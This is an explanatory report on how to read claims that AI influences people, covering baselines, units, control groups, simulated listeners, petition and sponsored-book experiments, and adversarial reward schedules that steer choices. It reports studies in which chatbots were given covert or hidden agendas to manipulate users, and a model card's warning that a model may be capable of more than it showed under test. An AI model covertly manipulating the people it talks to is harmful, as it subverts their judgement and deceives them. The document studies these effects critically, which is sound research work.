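# Baselines and Effect Sizes in Claims That AI Can Influence People

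## What a claim that AI influences people consists of

Research on AI persuasion measures how much contact with an AI system changes what people believe or do. The systems are nearly always large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In a typical experiment, participants state an opinion, talk with a chatbot instructed to change it, and then state their opinion again. Political scientists and psychologists run these experiments. AI companies and government bodies also run them, partly because persuasive AI could help someone swing a vote or run a scam.

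Two results seem to contradict each other. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems changed people's minds in text chats more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found that a chatbot that covertly argued against its users' views for eight weeks barely changed those views.

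Both can be true, because the two teams exposed people to very different things and compared them with different alternatives. A claim of influence has seven parts, and a headline usually includes only one or two.

| Part of the claim | Hackenburg and colleagues | Velez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who was exposed | Paid online survey participants | Registered voters in three US states, paid to use a chatbot |
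| To what | A text conversation about one political issue, typically 14 minutes long | Occasional arguments about universal basic income, slipped into everyday chats |
| Compared with what | Human persuaders, and an AI chat on a neutral topic | The same chatbot without the covert instruction |
| Measured how | Average of three 0–100 ratings | Average of three five-point ratings |
| In which unit | Percentage points | Standard deviations |
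| After how long | At once, and again 5 to 10 months later | At the end of the eight weeks |
| How it came to be published | Preregistered, except for the later follow-up | Preregistered, with some analyses added afterwards |

Most of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what people were exposed to. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered a mention of universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone). Velez and colleagues gave other participants in the same study one openly persuasive conversation on the subject, and it moved opinion about ten times as far as eight weeks of covert argument did.

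The last part of a claim, and the easiest to forget, is how the result came to be published. Readers need to know this because researchers and journals are more likely to publish striking results than null ones. Preregistration helps because researchers publicly file their plan before they collect the data, which leaves them less room to pick the most flattering analysis later.

### A small invented experiment

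Suppose a city is considering free buses, and researchers want to know whether a chatbot can raise support for the plan. They recruit 2,000 residents, who each rate the plan from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly support). The average rating is 50. A computer then randomly splits the residents into two groups of 1,000. One group spends ten minutes with a chatbot that argues for free buses, and the other spends ten minutes talking with the same chatbot about gardening. Everyone then rates the plan again. The bus group now averages 56 and the gardening group 52.

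Researchers call drawing lots random assignment. If the residents had chosen their own topic, those who picked buses would probably have cared about buses already, and nobody could have separated the chatbot's influence from that prior interest. With 1,000 people in each group, chance spreads age, income, politics and everything else almost evenly between them.

The gardeners are the control group, the people who do not receive the influence under test. Because they too chat with an AI, they are an active control. Their average rose by two points although no one had argued with them about buses, perhaps because a transport strike was in the news that day or because people drift towards agreement when they answer the same question twice. The treatment effect is the difference between the two groups afterwards, 56 minus 52, or 4 points. Comparing the bus group only with its own earlier average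 would have given 6.

The researchers could state this result in several units.

- A percentage point is a difference between two percentages, or one point on a 0–100 scale. The average ratings differ by 4 points; if 60% of the bus group and 54% of the gardeners end up in favour, support differs by 6.
- A standard deviation is, roughly, the typical distance of individual answers from their average. If it is 25 points here, the effect of 4 points is 0.16 standard deviations.
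- Odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not. In the bus group 600 people favour the plan and 400 do not, which gives odds of 1.5, against 1.17 among the gardeners.

All of these figures describe the same ten minutes of conversation. A reader who meets only one of them cannot work out the rest.

A different random assignment of people to the groups would have given a slightly different result. Researchers express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, which here runs from 1.8 to 6.2 points. If they repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. This interval excludes zero, so the effect is statistically significant. If the chatbot had made no difference, a gap of 4 points or more between the groups would occur by chance about three times in 10,000, which is below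 the customary cut-off of one in 20.

Significance depends on sample size as well as effect size. With 50 people in each group, the same 4-point gap would have an interval from about −6 to 14, so the researchers could not rule out that the chatbot had no effect. With 100,000 in each group, a gap of 0.3 points would easily be significant, even though it would be too small to notice in a campaign. The covert effect that Velez and colleagues measured was 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They call it statistically significant, but it only just is. They used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and the 95% interval touches zero.

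### Persuasion, manipulation and behavioural steering

Researchers use the words for influence loosely, and some disagreements about AI persuasion are about vocabulary. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, offers a usable set of distinctions. It treats persuasion as the broad category, covering any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. An experiment can record the change more easily than the aim behind it, so in this report persuasion means any change in a person's beliefs or actions caused by communication.

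Within that category, rational persuasion uses facts, reasons and evidence that the listener can weigh and reject. Manipulation bypasses or undermines the listener's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. A chatbot persuades opponents of free buses rationally if it gives them accurate figures from another city, but manipulates them if it invents a deadline or warns them that all their neighbours have already signed. Akbulut and colleagues count deception, the deliberate planting of false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation. They treat coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's choices, as related but distinct.

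Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as quite different. Under this definition, "AI persuades people" excludes lying, though it may include a good deal of it under a broader one.

A change in attitude does not reveal whether a participant responded to an honest argument, a manipulative one, or both, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy." They counted manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, separately from changes of mind. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one such cue when the researchers had told it to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when they had given it only a covert goal. Yet the two versions of the model did not differ significantly in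 how often they changed people's views on policy, so neither measure would have been a good substitute for the other.

Behavioural steering means shifting what people choose by arranging rewards, options or information, with or without argument. Picture a game with two buttons and a program that decides which of them pays out. The program can train players to prefer the left one without addressing a word to them. That is steering, but it is hardly persuasion, since nobody has communicated anything beyond the payouts. The closest term in Akbulut and colleagues is nudging, which alters the way options are laid out for a person; steering is wider, because it also covers rewards. (Their phrase "explicit steering" refers to something else, namely the researchers' instructions to the model.)

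Persuasion is not harmful in itself. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) surveys research in which language models draft vaccination appeals and write messages to help smokers quit. Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI's effect on real behaviour, rather than opinion, by having it raise money for Save the Children. A fraudster could use the same skill to steal someone's savings, and an experiment that recorded only how much money people gave would not distinguish the fraud from the charity appeal.

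Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, which comes from how influence works, from outcome harm, which comes from what it leads to. Manipulation always involves process harm, even when it fails, because it is an attempt to subvert the person's own judgement. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the new belief or action is bad for the person who adopts it. Honest argument involves no process harm of this kind, though it can still lead to a bad decision.

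Researchers can seldom observe serious outcome harm directly, because inflicting it would be unethical. The Google DeepMind study used invented food supplements, investment funds and campaigning organisations, and participants could give up at most a small bonus. The experiments therefore measure a change, and a claim of harm needs a further argument about what such a change would do outside the laboratory.

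### What makes influence a dangerous capability

A dangerous-capability claim should supply that further argument. It is a claim that a model can or cannot influence people enough to cause serious harm. Safety researchers make similar claims about weapons and hacking. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists psychological manipulation alongside chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber knowledge.

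*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, distinguishes capability, which is a potential, from realised harm, which also depends on where the model is running, what its user intends and whether a filter catches the output. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds propensity, the model's tendency to use an ability it has. A model might be able to manipulate people but almost never do so unless told to. That low propensity matters a great deal for the risk of accidents, but less for the risk of criminal use, because criminals will tell the model to manipulate people.

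Statistical significance in the bus experiment establishes only that the effect is probably not zero. To show that the influence is dangerous, someone would also need evidence that the effect is large, appears when people are deciding about their savings, their health or their vote, lasts until they act, and reaches people who aren't paid to listen. The harm would also have to exceed what leaflets, advertisements and human campaigners already do. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes several of these conditions in its own definition, which requires systematic and substantial change in high-stakes settings and, as a reasonable consequence, severe harm beyond what would occur without generative AI.

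Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows the gap between the two standards. It describes an experiment with 610 participants in which, on most measures, the model changed beliefs and behaviour significantly more than a set of printed arguments did. The company still concluded that the model had not reached its threshold for harmful manipulation. Whether the threshold is in the right place is open to argument, but reporting a significant effect is consistent with denying a dangerous one.

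A small effect can still be harmful. Velez and colleagues point out that even an effect as slight as the one they found could matter in a close election. This is reasonable, since a chatbot company can reach millions of voters at once, but their evidence is thin. When they applied their result to a hypothetical ballot on a basic income of $1,500 a month, covert persuasion shifted the vote by an estimated 1 percentage point, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, which includes zero.

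Claims that a model is not dangerous need just as much support as claims that it is. A small experiment that finds nothing significant may have missed a large effect, as the bus experiment would have done with 50 people in each group. Half-hearted instructions to the model or bored participants can also hide an ability. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, current tests are generally not good enough to rule out a given harmful capability. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (August 2026), a published summary of the model's properties and test results, places the model's ability to influence people below the company's alert threshold but warns that the model may be capable of more than it showed under test conditions.

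## Outcomes that count as influence: stated attitudes, actions and simulated targets

Studies of AI persuasion count very different outcomes as success. In the weakest, a language model judges text written by another model or plays the listener. Stronger studies ask people how persuasive a message is, what they now think, or what they intend to do. The strongest record what people actually do, which may take a few seconds or demand much more of them.

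Reviews sometimes average several of these outcomes together. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) drew on seven studies that between them measured attitude change, policy support, behavioural intentions, compliance and how effective readers thought a message was. Averaging such outcomes treats rating a message as effective and acting on it as equivalent forms of influence.

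### Models as judges and as stand-ins for people

A developer can cheaply test a model's arguments on thousands of simulated listeners overnight without harming anyone. But recent checks of whether the scores reflect influence on real people have been mostly discouraging.

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) collected 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion for others to challenge and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's view and the other had not. The researchers asked eight models to play the poster and judge each reply separately. Half the replies had worked, so random guessing would have been wrong 50% of the time. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time. The models also agreed with one another considerably more than with the human posters,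 so polling several models would not solve the problem. The posters tended to reward replies that brought in new material, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post.

Automated manipulation detectors are also poor at predicting whose beliefs will change. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing, and gave the model a hidden agenda in some conversations. They then ran existing detectors on the transcripts. Almost none of the scores correlated with how far people's beliefs had moved. The exception was a general persuasiveness rating, with a correlation of just 0.14 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The detectors may still be good at spotting manipulative language, which is their purpose.

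Models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them directly to predict each person's final belief. The correlations between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, but the best predictions still missed by an average of 14.3 points on a 100-point scale. Always predicting "no change" would have been almost as accurate, since people's beliefs moved by an average of about 16 points in either direction.

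Some researchers have a model play the person throughout a conversation. The simulated person may respond to things that would not sway a real one. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a persuader that only repeated, every turn, that the proposition was true (or false), and ranked it against five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. With an ordinary language model as the listener, repetition came second out of six. It came first when the researchers also told the listener how its beliefs were connected.

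Moore and colleagues built a different listener, which assigns explicit probabilities to a set of related beliefs and updates them after each message. Repetition ranked last against this listener. That result is more plausible, but there is still little evidence that the new listener resembles people. Its high score for human-likeness came from another language model, and its final beliefs were only marginally closer to those of real participants than the ordinary simulations' were. The experiment does show that the choice of simulated listener can determine which persuader looks most dangerous.

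The most direct check matches each simulation to a real person. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in the UK for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. The participants read three Reddit comments on each topic and answered again. Six models then simulated each participant. They were given the person's demographic details, answers to personality questions and starting opinion, along with the same comments.

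For five of the six models, the average final opinion did not differ significantly from the human average, but averages hide errors about individuals because errors in opposite directions cancel out. On a five-point scale, the models missed a person's actual answer by 0.64 to 0.90 points on average. The simulated opinions changed more often than people's did, though by smaller steps, and the models failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. When the models also had to generate the starting opinions, the simulations failed altogether. This is a serious problem for simulations that run over many rounds, because after the first round every model starts from an opinion it generated itself.

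Validation also has to test whether a simulation predicts how people's answers change. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) compared simulations with human experiments in several countries, and found that how closely the simulated answers resembled human ones was almost unrelated to how accurately the simulation estimated the treatment effect. A simulation can reproduce a country's opinions well and still be wrong about what would change them. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025) tested a chatbot meant to encourage environmentally friendly behaviour, and found that artificial participants exaggerated the change seen in real people. Simulated listeners can help researchers choose which prompts to try on people, but they cannot show on their own that a model is dangerous or that it is safe.

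### Ratings, attitude scales and the wish to please

People's ratings of how persuasive a message is do not show whether it changed their minds, because someone can find an argument well made and keep their own opinion. Noels and colleagues describe a study in which readers rated vaccination messages by GPT-3, an early language model, above official ones from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. These ratings do not establish that anyone became more willing to be vaccinated. Noels and colleagues also review a set of experiments in which messages tailored to people's personalities had smaller and less consistent effects on what people would pay or donate than on how persuasive the messages seemed.

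A change on an attitude scale is better evidence, and most of the prominent results use this measure, including Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison with expert persuaders. With a control group, the scale can show that a conversation changed the opinions people report, but not whether they mean what they report or would act on it.

One reason for doubt is experimenter demand, in which participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. In the invented bus experiment, people who have spent ten minutes with a chatbot praising free buses can easily guess why they are asked for a second rating. This is much harder for the gardening group to guess. If politeness adds one point to the bus group's average, one of the 4 points in the treatment effect is not persuasion. Random assignment does not remove this bias, because only the bus group gets the hint.

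Tests of whether survey respondents give the answers they think researchers want have been fairly reassuring. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five published designs from political science with more than 12,000 respondents and told a random subset what the researchers expected to find. This did not increase the treatment effects, which should have grown if respondents wanted to help. Even a $0.25 bonus for giving the expected answers changed the results in only some of the experiments and had no detectable effect on average. Inattention may partly explain these findings, since many respondents could not pick the hypothesis from a list shortly after reading it.

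Other researchers have found small demand effects. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) changed what participants believed about the researchers' aims in 11 classic tasks, and used the responses to estimate how far demand could distort the results. Their bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies that gave participants explicit cues about the researchers' aims. The cues shifted answers towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations on average, but the size of the shift varied considerably. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), concludes that the likely impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to handle it.

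Chatbot experiments may be more vulnerable than the surveys in these tests. Mummolo and Peterson argue that survey respondents struggle to guess a hypothesis because they see only one version of a short text within a longer questionnaire. Someone who has spent ten minutes arguing with a chatbot can guess it more easily. Asking the same question before and after the conversation could make the purpose even more obvious, although a 2021 study of repeated measure designs in survey experiments by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston found that asking twice made estimates more precise without biasing them.

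A demand effect of 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations would matter little beside a large persuasion effect, but it could account for much of a small one. Comparing two persuaders is safer than comparing one persuader with a neutral chat. If both persuaders are equally obvious about what they want, politeness raises both results by about the same amount and so has little effect on the difference between them.

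### Intentions and the petition experiments

A stated intention is closer to behaviour than an opinion is, but hypothetical intentions can be poor predictors of real decisions. Noels and colleagues mention an experiment in which people were more willing to act on legal advice from an AI than on advice from a lawyer. Stating that willingness did not commit them to a lawsuit.

A few experiments record real choices, such as which book people select, how much they give to charity or whether they put a small bonus into an invented investment fund. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of political action, two preregistered experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK.

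The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition, child poverty and the treatment of mother pigs. About one in five participants then chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The others talked with a model instructed to get them to sign, without revealing this aim. The conversations lasted about seven minutes. Afterwards the researchers asked everyone whether they wanted to sign. Those who said yes could go to a separate website, enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. Only people who completed every step counted as having signed, so the experiment measured action rather than intention.

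The first experiment, in September 2025, had 8,000 participants and 15 persuasive conditions, which combined five models with three types of conversation. The model was told to give information about the petition's subject, give information about the organisation, or follow a prompt drawn at random from a pool of 200. The second experiment, in March 2026, collected 9,950 responses and compared eight strategies. These included stirring up emotion, getting people to make a concrete plan, leading them through a series of growing commitments, and a "mega" strategy that let the model combine all the others freely.

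| Outcome, compared with a neutral chat | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Directed charity money to the petition's organisation rather than an alternative | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Donated from their own bonus | +£0.08 | Not measured |
| Clicked repeatedly to raise money (up to 100 clicks) | +2.3 clicks | Not measured |
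| Support for the petition | +0.20 standard deviations with issue information, +0.07 with random prompts | +0.15 standard deviations |

The result for signing is strong. It held across petitions and models, and all eight strategies in the second experiment raised signing by at least 16 points. The evidence on effort is much weaker. Each click earned the organisation £0.03, so the extra clicks were worth about 7 pence per person, and the effect is no longer statistically significant when the child poverty petition is excluded. A wish to please the researchers could explain some of the signing too, but handing over an email address and joining a mailing list is more to do out of politeness than moving a slider.

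### Why attitude tests can mislead about action

The more surprising finding is that a condition's effect on support for the petition was a poor guide to its effect on signing. Support and signing both rose on average, but the conditions that most increased one were not reliably those that most increased the other. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second, and neither differs significantly from zero.

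With only 15 conditions, the correlation of 0.05 has a 95% interval from about −0.47 to 0.55, so the analysis could have missed a moderate relationship. The comparison between prompts is more persuasive. In the first experiment, information about the issue raised support almost three times as much as random prompts did, yet the two raised signing by 12 and 13 points. In the second, the same information strategy was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at producing signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for the mega strategy.

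Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuading and mobilising are different processes. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mostly among those who already had. For example, someone who objects to the way farms treat mother pigs may never have signed a petition about it, and a chatbot can get them to sign one without changing their opinion.

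Evaluations that measure only attitudes are useful when the feared harm is a change of opinion, as in a campaign to spread a false belief. But they are a poor basis for deciding which model or prompt is most likely to change behaviour. Some of the eight strategies had no significant effect on attitudes yet produced many signatures, so a low score on an attitude test does not show that a model is harmless.

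Signing a petition has much lower stakes than the decisions that worry safety researchers, and evidence on more demanding behaviour is scarce. Noels and colleagues cite a three-week trial in which a friendly chatbot got people to start and finish more daily mindfulness exercises, which takes sustained effort but carries little risk. They also cite an analysis of consumer complaints, which found that those probably written with AI help won compensation or other relief about 10 percentage points more often. These complaints involved real money, but the consumers chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have had better cases to begin with.

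## Chance rates and simpler methods in experiments that steer choices

Recording what people choose avoids some of the problems of attitude scales, but some people would have made the target choice anyway. In a game with two buttons, players who choose at random press the target button about half the time, and a program has to beat this chance rate before anyone can say that it steered people. Whether the program needed AI to do so depends on how well a simpler method would have worked.

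### A network trained to exploit human habits

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) tested whether a machine could learn to steer people using rewards alone. In its main game, the player chooses between two squares on a screen 100 times, and each choice reveals either a smiley face worth one cent or a sad face worth nothing. Before each choice, a program sets whether the left square, the right square, both or neither will pay. The program is designed to make the player prefer one square, the target, but it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so it controls only when the rewards appear.

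The researchers built the program in three steps.

1. They trained a neural network to imitate human players. It learned from the choices of 484 people who had played the game without an adversary, and predicted each next choice from the choices and rewards so far.
2. They froze this imitation and trained a second network, the adversary, to play against it. The adversary earned a point whenever the imitation chose the target, and learned by trial and error which timing of rewards earned the most points.
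3. They let the adversary set the rewards for 157 people recruited online. The first network now only tracked each person's history, which the adversary used to place the next reward.

The adversary learned to put rewards on the target when the player was likely to choose it, and to use up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to see them. For example, some players tended to return to the target after trying the other square and getting no reward. The adversary then assigned a reward to the other square, which counted towards the required 25 but which the player never found.

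People chose the target 70% of the time on average. The imitation of human players had chosen it 76.4% of the time, so a test on simulated players alone would have overstated the adversary's advantage over chance by about a third (26 points instead of 20). The method also depended on an accurate imitation. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm instead of human data got the imitation of human players to choose the target only 58.1% of the time.

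The researchers compared the 70% with 50%, the even split that they say equal rewards "might naively" imply, rather than with a control group. For a game with no steering, 50% is a reasonable baseline if people have no favourite side or the target is equally often on the left and on the right. Against that baseline, the result is 20 extra target choices per 100.

Donnellan's (2021) public summary for CSIRO, the Australian science agency that employed two of the three researchers, reported that the AI was "successful about 70% of the time" but left out the baseline. By the same measure, a program that placed the rewards at random would be successful about 50% of the time. A reader could easily take the 70% figure to mean that the AI controlled seven people in ten, or that seven attempts in ten worked. Donnellan also describes the experiments as abstract and unrealistic. A CSIRO news release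 (2021) quotes the lead researcher calling the implications "potentially quite staggering" and gives no effect sizes.

### Errors in a button-pressing task

In the second game, players had to press the space bar when they saw one symbol, such as an orange circle, and hold back when they saw another, such as a blue triangle. They had to press on 315 of the 350 trials and hold back on the other 35. To cause more mistakes, the adversary could change only the order of the symbols, not how many times each appeared. It had no information about the individual player.

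A chance rate would be useless here. Someone who pressed at random would make about 175 errors, and someone who pressed every time would make 35, but neither figure is a good estimate of how an attentive person would do. Dezfouli and colleagues therefore used a comparison group of 770 people who saw the symbols in random order and made 9.5 errors on average. The 139 people who faced the adversary averaged 11.7.

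Donnellan reports that errors increased by "almost 25%." The relative increase is 23%, but the baseline was very low, and errors rose by only about 0.6 per 100 trials, from 2.7 to 3.3. Counting all the trials arguably understates the effect, since most of them are easy. If every additional error came on the 35 trials that required restraint, the increase would be about 6 per 100 of those trials. The researchers concede that the number of extra errors may seem modest, but argue that any significant change is an achievement in such a sparse task.

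The figure is less certain because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups. They collected the random-order data first, used it to train the imitation, and then recruited the adversary's players, so some of the difference could come from a change in who took part.

They also analysed only people with fewer than 32 errors, a cut-off that kept roughly the best three-quarters of the first group. This rule removes anyone who pressed the bar on every trial, but it also selects people by the outcome that the adversary was trying to change. If the adversary pushed someone from 30 errors to 34, that person dropped out of the analysis, and the average understated the effect. Conversely, a careless player whom the new order happened to help improve from 33 errors to 31 entered the analysis and raised the average. The first error seems more likely, but only an analysis of everyone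 could confirm that.

The adversary's main tactic was to move more of the restraint trials towards the end, when players were already making more mistakes on them. A researcher could have done something similar by hand. The experiment did not include such a version, so it cannot show how much the trained network added.

The third game also lacks a strong baseline. People played ten rounds as investors, deciding how much of 20 units to entrust to a program, which received triple that amount and chose how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, then less, and nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a program that repaid random proportions. But random repayment is a weak baseline, because it returns about half the money on average and isn't timed to build trust. A fixed rule, such as repaying half until the final round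 and then keeping everything, would have been a stronger one.

### What a hand-written rule achieved

A much better comparison exists for the two-square game, which Dezfouli and colleagues took from the Choice Engineering Competition. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced the competition and invited researchers to submit reward schedules that would draw people towards one of two options over 100 choices, with 25 rewards on each option. Static schedules fixed every reward in advance, and dynamic ones reacted to the player. The organisers wanted to know whether mathematical models of choice would beat psychological intuition.

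One simulation used players that followed Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each option from past rewards. An intuitive schedule, which put all the target option's rewards at the start and all the other rewards at the end, led these players to choose the target 55% of the time. A static schedule optimised for the algorithm reached 64%, and a neural network that adapted to each player reached 70%. These figures cannot serve as baselines for people, who may not learn in this way.

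The best result with people came from a rule that its designers wrote by hand. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, call it RaCaS, short for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick." They started from the idea that people like to feel they have worked out a pattern. If the player keeps choosing the target, it pays at these intervals:

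| Trials | The target pays on |
|---|---|
| 1–11 | every second choice |
| 12–25 | every third choice |
| 26–40 | every fourth choice |
| 41–60 | every fifth choice |
| 61–80 | every fourth choice |
| 81–100 | every third choice |

The pattern pauses when the player tries the other option and resumes only after the player returns to the target. After ten unrewarded choices in a row, the rule switches to an easier pattern. The rule places the other option's rewards on trials when the target is also due to give a reward, because a player following the pattern will choose the target on those trials. It places any remaining rewards for the other option at the end.

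RaCaS produced target choices 69.8% of the time across 262 players, more than any other entry, static or dynamic. Luck is unlikely to explain this result, although the top score among many entries is usually partly due to luck. The team had submitted two nearly identical versions, which the organisers tested on different people, and they scored 70.4% and 69.2%.

A trained network reached 70%, and a rule that fits in a short table reached 69.8%. The studies recruited players at different times and did not randomly assign them between the two methods. Even a single randomised experiment with groups of this size would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way, if players varied as much as they did under RaCaS. One method could be slightly better than the other, but there is no sign that the network gave its users a power to steer people that they could not have had without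 it.

The network did offer automation. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues needed a psychological insight and rounds of informal testing on colleagues, while Dezfouli and colleagues applied the same general method to three different games. This matters for misuse because more people can use a method that needs no insight, and they can use it for more tasks. But comparing 70% with 50% doesn't show how much effort the method saves.

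The organisers' paper and the RaCaS result seem to conflict, most likely because they describe different tracks. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) concluded that designs based on mathematical models were the most successful. According to Hebrew University's press release *Beyond intuition* (2025), the winning schedule used CATIE, a model that combines tendencies such as following trends and repeating the last choice. RaCaS was a dynamic entry, and Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe an earlier version of the organisers' paper as covering the static track.

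Intuition also did well in the static track. *Behind RaCaS*, the RaCaS team's account of the competition, reports that the team's best hand-designed static schedule reached roughly 64%, not significantly different from the winner. The press release, however, reports that the CATIE schedule significantly outperformed those based on intuition. Both statements could be true if the release compares CATIE with the intuitive schedules as a group. A demanding baseline for a new AI method in the two-square game is therefore about 64% if the method fixes its rewards in advance and about 70% if it adapts to the player.

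None of this cost the players much money. Under RaCaS they collected about 25 rewards, no more than they would have by choosing at random. Players who split their choices fairly evenly averaged 28 rewards, against 24.6 for the rest, a difference worth about three cents. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues accept that the effect may be weaker outside the laboratory, where correcting for publication bias has reduced estimates of the average effect of nudges.

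The simpler method used for comparison can also be the same AI with simpler instructions. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 233 people, in which a chatbot given only a manipulative objective could sway financial and emotional decisions as effectively as one also given established psychological strategies. A trial of this size could have missed a moderate difference between the two, but the result gives no reason to attribute the influence to those strategies.

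### Correcting for chance

A score of 70% means something different when chance is 50% than when chance is 20%. A simple correction expresses the result as a share of the distance between chance and complete success:

corrected score = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the observed share of target choices and c is the chance rate. The formula assumes that a program fully determines a share s of all choices and that the rest fall on the target at the chance rate. Then p = s + (1 − s)c, and solving for s gives the formula. Examiners use the same correction to remove lucky guesses from multiple-choice scores.

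For the network in the two-square game, the result is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, on a scale where 0 means the program had no effect and 1 means it steered every choice to the target. This is an average, so most players could have leaned slightly towards the target, or some could have leaned heavily while others did not lean at all. It therefore does not mean that the network controlled 40% of the players.

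The correction lets readers compare experiments with different numbers of options. In a book-choice experiment described below, 61.1% of people chose a sponsored book, when chance was 20%. The corrected score is (0.611 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.51. The raw figure is lower than the network's 70%, but the corrected one is higher. The two scores still describe different behaviour, because the network's score averages 100 quick clicks per person, while the book score records a single choice of something to read.

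### Sponsored books and the choice of baseline

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the US to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software randomly marked one in five displayed books as sponsored, without telling most participants. Some people used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

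The labels of the conditions matter, because the best-known comparison changes two things at once.

- In Search–Placement, the search page listed sponsored books first. Of 402 people, 22.4% chose one.
- In Chat–Placement, the chatbot displayed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. Of 403 people, 26.8% chose a sponsored one.
- In Chat–Persuasion, the display was the same, but the researchers told the model to persuade people to pick sponsored books. Of 404 people, 61.1% did.

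According to the abstract, AI persuasion "nearly triples" the rate of sponsored choices compared with search, from 22.4% to 61.2%. The 61.2% is a statistical estimate that weights the five models equally; the raw share is 61.1%. This comparison combines the effect of replacing a search page with a chatbot and the effect of instructing the chatbot to persuade. Comparing the two chatbot conditions isolates the effect of the instruction.

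| Baseline for the 61.1% | Difference in percentage points | Ratio | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance (20%) | 41.1 | 3.1 | 0.51 |
| Search–Placement (22.4%) | 38.8 | 2.7 | 0.50 |
| Chat–Placement (26.8%) | 34.3 | 2.3 | 0.47 |

The last column uses the formula above, with each baseline in place of c. When the baseline is a control group's rate, the corrected score is what political scientists call a persuasion rate, the share of people not already on the target side whom the exposure moved to it. Salvi and colleagues use the same term for the raw share who chose a sponsored book, so their "Persuasion Rate" of 22.4% under Search–Placement is almost entirely due to chance.

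The 20% baseline is more reliable here than the 50% baseline in the two-square game because the software assigned sponsorship at random. Some books are far more popular than others, but a popular book was no more likely to be sponsored than an obscure one. Without any promotion, people would therefore have picked sponsored books about a fifth of the time, whatever their tastes. This baseline is useful because every condition included some promotion, so no group of participants could have provided the figure.

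The effect is large against either baseline. Putting sponsored books first in the chat, the simpler method, raised their share by about 7 points above chance, and persuasion added another 34. This is much better evidence that AI contributed something than the two-square game provides.

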